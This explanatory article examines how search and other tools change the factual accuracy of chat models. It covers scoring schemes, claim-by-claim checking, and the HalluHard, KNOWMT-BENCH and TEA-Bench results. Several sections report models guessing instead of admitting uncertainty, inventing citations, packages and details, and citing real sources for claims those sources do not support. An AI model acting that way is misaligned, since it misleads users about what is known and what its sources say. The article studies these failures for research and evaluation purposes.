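# How access to search and other tools affects the factual accuracy of language models in conversation, and when it makes them worse

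## How a model uses a tool, and how its factual errors are counted

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its developer trains it on an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and then trains it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Their answers to factual questions are fluent but sometimes false, and researchers call these errors hallucinations.

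Most of these assistants can also use tools, such as a web search engine, a calculator or a company's database. Developers add search partly because they hope a model with access to sources will state fewer falsehoods. It often does, but using a tool can also cause new kinds of errors. Published tests give different results for the net effect, partly because the testers count errors differently.

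### What a model can state without a tool

Without a tool, a model can draw only on what training left in its parameters, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Papers call this parametric knowledge. It stays fixed once training ends (*Large Language Models Hallucination*, 2025), so an answer can be correct when the developer trains the model and wrong a year later. For example, on July 31, 2025, Myanmar's military junta formally ended a four-year state of emergency and announced an election for that December. *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) reports that six models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had out-of-date knowledge about these events. Later models may know about them, but every model's training text stops at some date.

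Obscure facts are a different problem, because the training text may contain them and the model may still get them wrong. Spelling and grammar follow patterns, which a model can learn. A stranger's birthday follows none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove a result about such arbitrary facts in a simplified setting: after the first stage of training, a model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appeared exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays appeared once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of things seen only once in a sample to estimate how much the sample had missed altogether. Country capitals, which turn up again and again, rarely cause trouble. (The result covers only the first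 stage. Later training can bring the rate down, for instance by teaching the model to admit that it lacks an answer.)

Models can also fail to recall facts they have stored. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. The first test gave the model the original passage, cut off just before the fact, and checked whether it could supply the missing piece. The second asked about the fact without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions (where a band played its first gig, and which band played its first gig there). The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, reproduced 95–98% of the facts in the first test, but when they had to answer without reasoning first, they failed to recall 25–33% of the facts in the second. The second test was strict, since a model had to get all four questions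 right most of the time. Still, the failures were mostly on obscure facts and reversed questions, and letting the models reason before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts they had stored but could not recall directly.

So search may help even with a fact that the model has, in some sense, already stored, and there is often no clear yes-or-no answer to whether a model knows something. This makes it harder to tell when a search is necessary. Wikipedia is also one of the easiest sources for a model, since developers are likely to favor it in training. A figure of 95–98% there is weak evidence about facts from sources such as the minutes of a town meeting.

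The simplest case is private facts, such as a user's calendar or a shop's current stock, which were never in the training text. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on its Claude models, says that a model needs a tool to fetch anything outside its training data or specific to the developer's own system.

In all of these cases the model could abstain by declining to give a definite answer, saying that it does not know, or asking for more detail, but it often guesses instead. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three assistants, without web search, what "PGGB" stands for, and all three answered wrongly. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth," DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy," and Claude named an investment fund.

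### One turn of a conversation with a search tool

A model cannot search anything by itself. It can only write text, including a structured request that some other program then carries out. This request is a tool call. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, another page of its developer documentation, prints a complete example about Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory. The turn runs like this:

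1. The model receives the conversation so far, along with a description of each available tool and the inputs that it takes.
2. The model either answers at once or writes a tool call. Here it writes that it will search for when Shannon was born, followed by a request that names the search tool and gives the query "claude shannon birth date."
3. A program runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. In this case the result is Shannon's Wikipedia article.
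4. With this longer input, the model either writes another call or gives its answer. Here it answers that Shannon was born on April 30, 1916, in Petoskey, Michigan, and attaches a link and a short quotation.

Steps 2 to 4 can repeat many times. According to Anthropic, a question about a single fact typically takes one to three searches, while a comparison of several things can take ten or more. If a search fails, the model receives an error message, and if nothing matches, it receives an empty list. It still has to reply to the user in either case. Search results also stay in the input for later turns, so a misleading page from the second exchange is still there in the sixth.

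An error can occur at any step of this loop. The model might skip a search it needed, or search for the wrong Shannon. The page it finds might be wrong, or the model might give an answer that doesn't match a correct page.

In some systems, the model doesn't choose whether to search. In the basic form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a program searches a document collection or the web for relevant passages and adds them to the model's input before the model responds. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the ideal result, in which the model answers correctly if the passages and its knowledge from training together contain enough information, and otherwise abstains or asks for more. OpenAI offers both designs. In its Chat Completions interface, a search model always retrieves from the web before it responds. In its Responses interface, the model can choose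 whether to search, and a reasoning model can refine its searches as it reads.

Retrieval that runs on every message never skips a necessary search, but it also adds passages when they aren't useful, and a passage can closely resemble the question without answering it. Letting the model decide when to search avoids some of these passages, but it depends on the model searching at the right moments. Anthropic says that Claude searches when a request depends on information that is current, changing or outside its training data, and answers directly from "established facts." That rule is sensible for news and prices, but seems less reliable for obscure facts that never change. A birthplace, for example, is an established fact, but the Wikipedia experiment suggests that a model may fail to recall it.

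### False statements and ungrounded ones

In the Shannon example, the quotation attached to the answer gives the dates of Shannon's birth and death and then breaks off, because Anthropic limits these quotations to 150 characters. Shannon was born in Petoskey, but the quotation doesn't mention the town, so a reader who has only the quotation cannot confirm it.

Whether a true statement without a source counts as a hallucination depends on the definition. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) defines hallucinations as "plausible but false statements generated by language models." Other researchers ask whether a statement is grounded, meaning that an identifiable source supports it, such as a cited page, a tool's output or something the user said. If a model writes that Claude Shannon was born in Petoskey and gives no source, the statement is ungrounded, but it isn't a hallucination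 by OpenAI's definition because it is true.

A grounded statement can also be false, as when a model faithfully copies a wrong date from a web page. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) uses a similar distinction from earlier work between factuality errors, which conflict with what is known about the world, and faithfulness errors, which conflict with the supplied text or instructions.

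Search gives a model sources to ground its statements in, but the grounded statements are only as accurate as those sources. With search, a model can also cite a real page for something the page does not contain, an error it can hardly make without sources. The same system could therefore improve a lot under one definition of hallucination and only a little under the other, so a hallucination rate is hard to interpret without knowing which definition the testers used.

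### Checking a long answer claim by claim

A long answer usually mixes true and false statements, so a single verdict on the whole answer is not very informative. Researchers instead split the answer into small claims and check each one. *DecMetrics* (2025) gives the example of a sentence about a performer named Ash, who has comedic timing and can play characters from the quirky to the dramatic. The sentence is split into four claims, which cover Ash's comedic timing, ability to play many characters, quirky roles and serious roles.

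Each claim must follow from the original sentence and make sense on its own, with names in place of pronouns. In the standard procedure described in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), a program then retrieves evidence for each claim, for example from Wikipedia or a web search, and a checking model labels the claim "supported" or "not supported." The hallucination rate is the number of claims labeled "not supported" divided by the number checked.

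The checker is itself a language model with a search tool, and it makes mistakes too. One widely used checker, SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), runs five rounds of Google queries for each claim, then judges whether the results support it. It uses only the snippets in the search results and never opens the pages. Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026), in *HALLUHARD*, a test of multi-turn question answering, point out that SAFE can therefore mark a true claim as unsupported because the relevant passage is further down the page. It can also accept a false claim because a snippet is ambiguous. On a small sample of about 120 claims, SAFE agreed with human annotators 81.8% of the time about whether a source supported the content, while the two annotators agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.

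The error rate per claim also doesn't measure how much an answer covers. A model can lower its rate by making only a few safe claims, and a longer answer can contain more false claims than a shorter one even if its error rate is lower.

### Right, wrong and abstained

Short questions with a single correct answer are easier to score. The model gets the answer right, gets it wrong or abstains. Many tests report only accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly, so a wrong answer lowers the score as much as "I don't know" does. OpenAI illustrates the problem with results from SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions. Its o4-mini model answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and abstained on 1%. A newer model, GPT-5-thinking-mini, answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and abstained on 52%. The older model's accuracy was two percentage points higher, but it gave nearly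 three times as many wrong answers.

Search can produce the same kind of puzzle. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, a model is asked 100 questions, first without search and then with it. In the last two rows, a right answer earns one point and an abstention earns nothing.

| Invented example | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 | 65 |
| Wrong | 20 | 30 |
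| Abstained | 40 | 5 |
| Wrong share of attempted answers | 33% (20 of 60) | 32% (30 of 95) |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 1 point | 20 | 35 |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 3 points | −20 | −25 |

The developer can announce that search raised accuracy by 25 percentage points. A critic can reply that users now receive 30 wrong answers instead of 20, a 50% increase. Among the answers that the model attempted, the share that were correct barely changed. All three calculations are correct, so whether the result counts as an improvement or a harm depends on the measure used.

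Kalai and colleagues recommend deducting points for wrong answers, which gives one way to choose between the model with search and the model without it. If each wrong answer loses *L* points, the model scores 40 − 20*L* without search and 65 − 30*L* with it. The two scores are equal when *L* is 2.5, so search helps if the penalty is smaller than that and hurts if it is larger. The penalty is surely low for a pub quiz, but for drug doses it could be far above 2.5. The model would then score higher without search, but both scores would be negative, and a model that never answered would beat either. Real models can score below zero too. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 all did so on SimpleQA when Kalai and colleagues deducted the equivalent of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer and stated the scoring rule in each question.

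Totals also don't show which answers changed. Search might have turned 35 abstentions into 25 right answers and 10 wrong ones and changed nothing else. The table would look the same if search had also made five right answers wrong and produced five more right answers on other questions. Only a question-by-question comparison can show whether the tool spoiled right answers or just led the model to attempt more questions.

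Some questions can't be answered from the available information, such as the birthday of someone who has never made it public. The correct response is to abstain, so some researchers report both answer accuracy (the share of answerable questions the model gets right) and abstention accuracy (the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains). Suppose 15 of the 100 invented questions are unanswerable. Without search, the model abstained 40 times, so it could have abstained on all 15. With search, it abstained only five times, so it must have made up answers to at least ten of them.

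## What web search does to errors in multi-turn question answering

Researchers were adding retrieval to chatbots before ChatGPT existed. Chatbots in 2021 wrote fluently but got basic facts wrong. One gave the French footballer Thierry Henry's birth year as 1931 instead of 1977 and wrote that he had played for England's youth teams. In *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) tried to prevent such errors by having the chatbot consult Wikipedia before it replied.

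Question-answering systems already worked this way, though in a conversation it is harder to know what to look up. A standalone question usually makes a decent search query, but the last message in a chat might be "Which one of his songs is your favorite?", and the system has to work out from earlier messages that the user means Elvis Presley.

Shuster and colleagues used a neural network, called a retriever, to convert the conversation so far into a list of numbers. The retriever had already converted passages of Wikipedia in the same way, so it could quickly find the ones whose numbers matched best, usually five. BART, a language model with 400 million parameters, then read these passages alongside the conversation and wrote the reply. In some designs, the model processed each passage separately and averaged its predictions of the next word, giving more weight to passages that matched better.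 In others, it could use all the passages at once. As in basic RAG, the retriever ran for every reply.

Researchers from the lab then read about 100 replies from each design, on topics absent from the training conversations, and marked whether any part of a reply was false. Without retrieval, 68.2% of the replies contained a hallucination. With retrieval, between 7.9% and 21.5% did, depending on the design. The paper's summary describes this as a reduction of "over 60%," which matches the best design's drop in percentage points (60.3). The relative reduction was 88% for the best design and 68% for the worst.

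The best design's hallucination rate rose from 7.9% to 19.8% when the retriever supplied 25 passages instead of five. The chatbot also relied on a copy of Wikipedia that could be out of date. One reply named Henry as the current manager of the French club Monaco, which was true when Shuster and colleagues collected the copy but not by the time they wrote the paper.

These are large effects on a very small model. BART retained little from training about most topics, so almost any relevant passage helped. Later models retain much more, which leaves fewer errors for search to fix on easy questions.

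### How far search gets on short questions

Language models that can search the web make few errors on short questions with a single correct answer. Fan and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking answers 95.1% of the questions in SimpleQA correctly when it can search the web, and that GPT-4o Search Preview, an older model built for searching, answers 90% correctly. An estimated 3% of the benchmark's entries contain errors, so even a perfect system would score about 97%. The two models in OpenAI's example of guessing and abstaining answered less than a quarter correctly, presumably without search, but both are smaller than GPT-5-thinking, so search accounts for only part of the difference.

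Google DeepMind's FACTS, a suite of factuality tests, also has a part in which models search the web. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* points out that Google's own model came first, although Google took some precautions, such as using outside sources and keeping a set of questions private so that developers can't tune their models to it. A more basic limitation of FACTS as a measure of search is that models answer different questions with search than without it. A higher score on the search part could mean that search helped or that the questions were easier.

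To measure the effect of search, researchers need to test the same model on the same questions with search on and then off. The questions also have to be hard enough that the model makes errors without search. Fan and colleagues note that on LongFact, a test that asks for long answers on well-documented topics, GPT-5 models can reach a hallucination rate of around 1% without browsing. Search could hardly lower that rate.

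### How HalluHard works

Fan and colleagues designed HalluHard to stay difficult even for models that can search. It has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, scientific research and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. One law question asks whether a witness's testimony is admissible in the trial of a mechanic accused of assaulting a nurse. The night before the alleged crime, the mechanic told the witness he planned to visit his mother, 1,000 miles away. One coding question asks for five Scala libraries that do a particular job. The research questions come from the abstracts of scientific papers, half of them obscure (5 to 30 citations) and half famous (more than 1,000).

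The papers date from 2023 or earlier, and the medical guidelines were public before 2023. Fan and colleagues chose old papers so that the models would have seen them in training. If search helps here, it must therefore do so mostly by supplying details that a model never learned properly or can't recall exactly, rather than recent news.

After the model answers, another language model plays the user and writes a follow-up question based on the conversation so far. It does this twice, so each conversation has three turns. Each question comes with an instruction to support factual claims with inline citations.

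For law, research and medicine, an automated system that Fan and colleagues call the judge then checks the answers:

1. A language model extracts individual claims along with the source cited for each. It passes over claims that have no citation, as well as statements of uncertainty.
2. The judge searches Google for evidence, up to five times per claim, and stops when it has enough. Unlike SAFE, the older checker that relies on search snippets, it can open the pages and read PDFs.
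3. It keeps the most relevant passages, up to about 1,500 words.
4. It decides whether the source exists as cited and whether the source supports the claim. If it can't tell, a model with its own web search takes over.

A claim that fails either check counts as a hallucination. This is a strict test of whether claims are grounded. A claim fails if the source supports only part of it, and a small error in the citation can also be enough. The judge rejected one reference to a physics article because the model gave the pages as 637–644 when the article ran to page 645, but a human annotator accepted the same reference.

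To test the judge, Fan and colleagues had two postgraduate students check about 120 research claims by hand. The judge agreed with the students' consensus on 97.0% of claims about whether the source was real, and on 87.9% about whether the source supported the claim. The students agreed with each other on 93.5% and 92.5%, respectively. In law, a human reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts and agreed with 94% of them on the source and 86% on the content, though seeing the verdicts may have encouraged agreement. Most disagreements about content concerned how literally a source has to back up a claim. The judge was sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient, and these errors partly cancel out in an average, so the overall rates are probably more reliable than any single verdict.

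Coding answers rarely cite sources, so Fan and colleagues judged them differently. They used GPT-5-mini with web search to check each response as a whole for invented packages, imports and functions. A response counted as hallucinated if it contained even one.

### What happened when the models could search

Fan and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Thinking both with and without search. They left out Google's Gemini with search because the judge couldn't open the links it returned, and the open-weight models because their interfaces had no built-in search. The table gives the hallucination rates, averaged over the three turns.

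| Field and unit | Opus 4.5 without search | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 without search | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law (claims) | 44.8% | 33.0% | 33.5% | 35.6% |
| Research (claims) | 84.0% | 29.6% | 75.3% | 52.6% |
| Medical guidelines (claims) | 85.6% | 29.2% | 74.0% | 48.8% |
| Coding (whole responses) | 25.7% | 29.0% | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Average | 60.0% | 30.2% | 53.8% | 38.2% |

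Search halved the average error rate for Opus 4.5 and cut it by more than a quarter for GPT-5.2 Thinking. Moving from Anthropic's smallest model of that generation, Haiku 4.5, to its largest, Opus 4.5, lowered the average by 19.5 percentage points without search. Turning on search had a larger effect, lowering it by another 29.8 points. Among the GPT models, the choice of model mattered more than search. Without search, GPT-5.2 Thinking's rate was 31.3 points lower than GPT-5-nano's, and search lowered it by a further 15.6.

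The averages give equal weight to three percentages of claims and one percentage of whole responses, which makes them a bit odd. They also obscure how much the effect varied by field. Opus's error rate fell by more than 54 points in both research and medicine, which account for nearly all of its improvement. GPT improved in every field except law.

Even with search, close to a third of Opus's claims in HalluHard's three citation fields failed the judge's checks. On SimpleQA, a model with search gets about one question in twenty wrong or leaves it unanswered. The failure rate is higher on HalluHard partly because its questions are harder and partly because it requires paragraphs of specific claims, each tied to a source that contains it, while a SimpleQA answer can be a single name or date.

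### Wrong sources and misreported ones

A model can fail the judge's checks by citing a source that doesn't exist, describing a source wrongly, or citing a real source for something it doesn't support. Fan and colleagues give an example of misreporting in a claim about SimpleQA, which cites the correct paper but says the test covers "time-sensitive knowledge." In fact, SimpleQA's questions had to have answers that don't change over time.

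For the research questions, we can separate these two failures using the published rates. The middle row of this table is the total hallucination rate minus the rate of wrong sources.

| Share of research claims | Opus 4.5 without search | Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 without search | GPT-5.2 with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source doesn't exist as cited | 38.6% | 7.0% | 28.1% | 6.4% |
| Real source, but it doesn't support the claim | 45.4% | 22.6% | 47.2% | 46.2% |
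| Passed both checks | 16.0% | 70.4% | 24.7% | 47.4% |

Search nearly eliminated wrong sources for both models, probably because a model can copy a title and an author from a search result instead of recalling them. Opus also misreported half as often with search, while GPT's misreporting rate barely changed.

That comparison is slightly unfair to GPT, because with search it cited many more real sources and so had more chances to misreport one. Among claims with a real source, the share GPT misreported fell from 66% without search to 49% with it. Opus still improved far more, with its share falling from 74% to 24%.

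Fan and colleagues think the difference comes from the kinds of pages the models find. Claude cited many more encyclopedia-style pages, while GPT more often retrieved research papers. Many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models couldn't open from the links in their search results, so GPT may have cited papers for details it had no way to check. This explanation is plausible but untested. If it is right, GPT's result is partly due to the search tool, and GPT might do much better with a version that could open PDFs. Opus's lower rate would also be partly due to citing easier sources, since encyclopedia pages usually state facts plainly and the judge can open them.

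### Do required citations penalize models without search?

A model that cites a paper from memory may get the claim right and the citation wrong, much as a doctor may remember the medicine but not the textbook page it came from. Under HalluHard's rules, an answer with that kind of error fails.

In the research figures, search lowered Opus's hallucination rate by 54.4 points, and 31.6 of those came from fewer wrong sources. For GPT, fewer wrong sources account for 21.7 of the 22.7 points. Some of the claims with wrong sources may well have been true, but it isn't possible to tell how many from the rates, because the judge has to fail the content of any claim whose source fails. This rule is in the judge's printed instructions for law, and the instructions for the other fields are similar.

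Many of the claims counted in the 60.0% average for Opus without search were probably true but attached to a wrong or unsuitable source, so that figure isn't the share of its claims that were false. The same applies to the 30.2% average with search, though less so because fewer sources were wrong. We can't tell from HalluHard whether search halves the number of false statements.

Citations do not explain the whole gap. The coding tasks required no sources, and GPT's error rate on them still fell by half with search. Fan and colleagues also ran a separate experiment with 350 short questions, some of which asked for plain facts about little-known artworks and papers, such as who made them and when. The models had trouble with these obscure items and were more likely to abstain when the item was made up. Fan and colleagues suggest that the training text contains just enough about an obscure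 paper to make a guess worthwhile. Search should help with such questions even when no one asks for a citation.

There is also a practical argument for counting bad citations as errors. A lawyer who files a brief citing an invented case is in trouble even if the legal point is sound. And a model without search can avoid these errors by saying that it can't verify a source, which the judge doesn't count as a hallucination. This option is limited, though, because the instructions with every question push the model to cite something.

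The citation requirement probably overstates how much search improves the accuracy of what models write, but it fairly measures how much search helps readers confirm it.

### Two results where search looked harmful

Hallucination rates rose with search in two combinations of model and subject. Opus's rate in coding rose from 25.7% to 29.0%, and GPT's rate in law rose from 33.5% to 35.6%. Search may have caused either increase, or it may be due to chance in which responses and claims Fan and colleagues sampled.

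The sample sizes allow a rough estimate of sampling error. If a share *p* of *n* independent items are hallucinated, the standard error of that share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). Chance is an unlikely explanation for a difference between two such shares only if the difference exceeds about twice its own standard error.

In coding, the error rates with and without search each come from 600 responses. Their standard errors are about 1.8 and 1.9 points, so the difference between them has a standard error of about 2.6 points and a 95% margin of error of about 5 points either way. The 3.3-point rise is within that margin. In law, GPT's error rate comes from 1,472 claims without search and at most 1,500 with it. The margin there is about 3.4 points, so the 2.1-point rise is also within it.

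These margins are probably too narrow. Three responses from one conversation aren't independent, and neither are up to 15 claims from one conversation about the same legal problem. In the worst case, where all three coding responses in a conversation stand or fall together, the margin for coding would be nearly 9 points. (Using the same opening questions with and without search pulls the other way, but the published rates don't show by how much.)

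Other results from Fan and colleagues also suggest that a change of 2 or 3 points means little. They ran an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-thinking, at three temperature settings, which control how randomly it chooses words. Its rate in law moved between 64.6% and 69.4%, in no consistent direction. GPT-5.2's rate in law without search was 28.8% at low reasoning effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high, a spread almost four times as large as the supposed harm from search.

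The coding rise also looks uneven across languages. Opus gave 20 more bad responses out of 600 with search, and 13 of them were in Elixir, one of the four programming languages. Its rate of bad responses in R didn't change. GPT improved in all four languages with search, and its rate in Elixir fell from 35.0% to 18.0%.

Neither rise exceeds sampling error, so neither is good evidence that search made the model worse. Search may still have done harm in these cases. Even with the narrower margin, the coding data are compatible with anything from a 2-point improvement to an 8-point deterioration.

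The law result is more informative as evidence that GPT didn't get the large benefit from search that it got in other fields. Its rate fell by more than 22 points in both research and medicine, and a fall anywhere near that size in law would have been obvious. Search can help with legal questions, since Opus improved there by 11.8 points, far more than chance would explain. But Opus had a higher rate to begin with, and search only brought it down to about GPT's rate without search. Perhaps GPT's training already covered most of what a search could find on these legal questions. This is a guess, because Fan and colleagues don't break down the two models' law errors by type.

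### What changes over several turns

Fan and colleagues found that hallucination rates in law, research and medicine tended to rise from one turn to the next. A model's earlier mistakes stay in its input, and it may build on them. In the research conversations, models repeated between 4% and 20% of their wrong first-turn references in later turns. GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated the largest share, 34 of 166. Opus repeated only 10 of 256, so copying old citations can't be the main reason for later errors in every model. Follow-up questions may also be harder, because they tend to ask for more detail.

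In coding, by contrast, error rates fell over the three turns. Fan and colleagues noticed that these conversations usually start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function or handling one special case, which leaves the model less room to make things up. So whether errors increase in a longer conversation depends on how the requests change.

The count of repeated references included only models working without search, so it can't show whether a fresh search would stop the repetition. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *KNOWMT-BENCH*. They collected 801 questions about medicine, finance and law that need a paragraph-length answer, and wrote one to four earlier questions leading up to each. The model answers all of them in order, so the conversation includes its own earlier answers, but only the last answer is scored. They also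 asked each final question by itself to measure how much the earlier conversation worsens the answer.

Their scoring differs from HalluHard's. One language model splits each answer into statements, and another compares these with a reference answer checked by human experts. The factual score combines the share of statements that the reference supports with the share of the reference's facts that the answer covers. The hallucination score is calculated the same way, but from contradictions. Both scores run from 0 to 100. A made-up detail that the reference doesn't mention lowers the factual score but doesn't count as a hallucination. This is one reason the hallucination scores are so much lower than HalluHard's rates.

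Most of the models did worse on a question asked in conversation than on the same question asked alone. The number of turns made no clear difference to factual accuracy, so Chen and colleagues suspected that the content of the earlier answers was the cause. They replaced weaker models' earlier answers with GPT-4o's and left the final question unchanged. The weaker models' final answers then contained more correct facts and fewer contradictions.

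Chen and colleagues next added retrieval to one model, Qwen-2.5-7B, which has about 7 billion parameters. They varied when the model retrieved and whether the query contained only the current question or also the conversation.

| Qwen-2.5-7B | Factual score (higher is better) | Hallucination score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone, no retrieval | 19.67 | 3.57 |
| Conversation, no retrieval | 17.15 | 3.77 |
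| Question alone, with retrieval | 42.92 | 1.98 |
| Conversation, retrieval for last question only, query is the question | 42.55 | 2.43 |
| Conversation, retrieval for last question only, query is the conversation | 41.59 | 2.78 |
| Conversation, retrieval at every turn, query is the question | 43.15 | 2.14 |
| Conversation, retrieval at every turn, query is the conversation | 39.97 | 2.48 |

Retrieval more than doubled the factual score. Earlier turns in the conversation reduced the score by about 13% without retrieval, but by less than 1% with retrieval for the last question only.

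Retrieving at every turn worked best, presumably because better early answers leave fewer mistakes to build on. It probably roughly cancels the damage. Chen and colleagues say it reverses the decline, since 43.15 is higher than the 42.92 for the question alone, but a difference of 0.23 points on one small model is too little to support that. The hallucination score was also slightly worse than for the question alone, at 2.14 against 1.98.

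Another experiment used an added instruction instead of retrieval on a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. The model was instructed to rely mainly on its own knowledge and not on the earlier conversation. Its factual score in conversation rose from 21.16 to 23.11, but its hallucination score worsened slightly, from 4.25 to 4.34. Retrieval improved both scores in Qwen, though the two experiments used different models.

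Chen and colleagues got worse answers when the search query included the whole conversation, while Shuster and colleagues found in 2021 that using only the last message was much worse. The kind of last message probably explains the difference. In *KNOWMT-BENCH* it is a complete question, so the earlier turns add mostly noise. In the 2021 chats it could be a remark about "his songs," which is useless as a query without the artist's name. A system for real conversations has to handle both kinds, for example by rewriting the last message into a complete question before it searches.

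### Newer models

Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 came out in late 2025, and their developers have since released stronger models. It is hard to tell whether the share of claims that fail even with search has dropped from a third, because developers often measure hallucinations with their own tests.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), the safety report for two models added to ChatGPT that month, measures hallucinations on three sets of difficult prompts: fact-heavy ChatGPT conversations, conversations in which users had flagged errors, and hard medical, legal and financial questions. A grading model with web access checks the answers for factual errors. The larger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made roughly 60% fewer errors on all three sets than an earlier model, GPT-5.5 Instant. The smaller one, GPT-5.6 Luna, made over 60% fewer on the medical, legal and financial questions and about 30% fewer on the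 other two sets. The section on hallucinations gives no HalluHard score, and OpenAI doesn't specify there whether the models could search while answering. If they could, some of the improvement might come from better searching.

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview are clearer on this point. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online digest of Anthropic's report on the model, Mythos Preview took three tests of factual knowledge without web search or any other tool. On one of them, a set of difficult questions written by people, it answered 60.1% correctly, compared with 41% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview was unsure about 12.9%, so it got 27% wrong.

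## What everyday tools do in emotional support conversations

Someone who tells a chatbot about a layoff or a breakup usually isn't asking a factual question, but facts come up once the chatbot gives advice. Suggesting a walk in a nearby park, for example, assumes that there is one and that it isn't raining. In *TEA-Bench*, Sui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether everyday tools such as maps and weather reports reduce the number of such details that models make up. Unlike in HalluHard, where the questions require facts and citations, the model in these conversations chooses how many facts to include, so it can also avoid errors by offering only sympathy.

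### How TEA-Bench works

The test has 81 scenarios, adapted from an existing collection of descriptions of people in distress. A language model gave each scenario a plausible time, city and type of place, such as a café or a hospital, and a map service supplied a real location to match. Sui and colleagues then reviewed the scenarios by hand and removed the implausible ones.

The model being tested can call 31 tools in seven groups: maps, weather, news, Wikipedia, music, Reddit and a set of utilities that return the user's time and location or the text of a web page. The weather, news and Reddit tools return results for the scenario's date instead of today's, so every model works under the same conditions.

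Another language model plays the user in one of two styles. Action-oriented users cheer up by doing something and are open to practical suggestions. Emotion-oriented users want someone to listen before they accept advice. Each scenario runs once with each style, so each model has 162 conversations with tools and 162 without. Each conversation lasts at most 15 turns.

After each reply, a checking model looks for concrete details, such as places, events, weather and named things, and tries to trace each one to something the user said or a tool returned. Sympathy and generic suggestions, such as writing in a journal, don't count as factual content. A vague phrase like "a nearby park" is acceptable if a tool has found a park. If any detail can't be traced, the whole reply counts as hallucinated.

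Suppose that a conversation *d* has *T* replies from the model, that *F* of them contain factual content, and that *H* of them contain a hallucination. The three factuality measures are:

- factual content ratio = *F* / *T*
- hallucination ratio = *H* / *T*
- hallucination rate = *H* / *F*, if *F* is greater than zero

If five of the eight replies in a conversation contain factual content and two of those five contain a hallucination, then 62.5% of the replies have factual content, 25% have a hallucination, and 40% of the replies with factual content have a hallucination. Sui and colleagues calculate these three percentages for each conversation and then average them across conversations, so a short conversation counts as much as a long one. The third average excludes conversations without factual content. All three measures count replies, so a reply with one invented detail counts the same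 as a reply with several.

### Hallucination rates fell for all nine models

The nine models date from 2024 and 2025. The table lists them by how far their hallucination rate fell, along with a support score out of 100 for the quality of the conversation. (The falls use unrounded rates.)

| Model | Hallucination rate without tools | With tools | Fall in points | Relative fall | Support score without tools | With tools |
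|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64.9% | 21.0% | 43.9 | 68% | 66.7 | 77.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 71.2% | 31.4% | 39.8 | 56% | 71.9 | 79.3 |
| Qwen-plus | 68.8% | 34.9% | 33.9 | 49% | 72.7 | 78.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50.6% | 34.0% | 16.6 | 33% | 74.4 | 79.0 |
| Qwen3-14B | 21.8% | 12.5% | 9.3 | 43% | 76.8 | 76.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 25.0% | 18.4% | 6.5 | 26% | 76.7 | 81.1 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 62.5% | 57.6% | 4.9 | 8% | 77.1 | 78.7 |
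| Qwen3-8B | 11.4% | 7.2% | 4.3 | 37% | 77.4 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 14.5% | 11.7% | 2.8 | 19% | 80.2 | 81.2 |

The average rate fell from 43.4% to 25.4%. A rate can fall because a model makes fewer ungrounded statements or because it makes more grounded ones, and the other two measures help to tell these apart. Subtracting the hallucination ratio from the factual content ratio gives the share of replies whose facts were all grounded. Here are the results for five of the models, rounded to whole numbers, without tools and then with them:

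| Out of 100 replies | No factual content | Grounded facts only | At least one hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24 → 34 | 21 → 48 | 55 → 17 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21 → 22 | 18 → 53 | 61 → 26 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 36 → 31 | 23 → 29 | 42 → 41 |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 → 46 | 44 → 45 | 16 → 9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48 → 48 | 44 → 47 | 9 → 5 |

With tools, Qwen3-235B stated facts about as often as before, but far more of them were grounded. Gemini's facts were also better grounded, and it stated them slightly less often. Qwen3-14B mostly just stated fewer facts. Qwen3-Next-80B hallucinated in almost as many replies as before, and its hallucination rate fell mainly because it added grounded facts in other replies. With emotion-oriented users, the share of its replies containing a hallucination rose slightly, from 36.4% to 36.7%.

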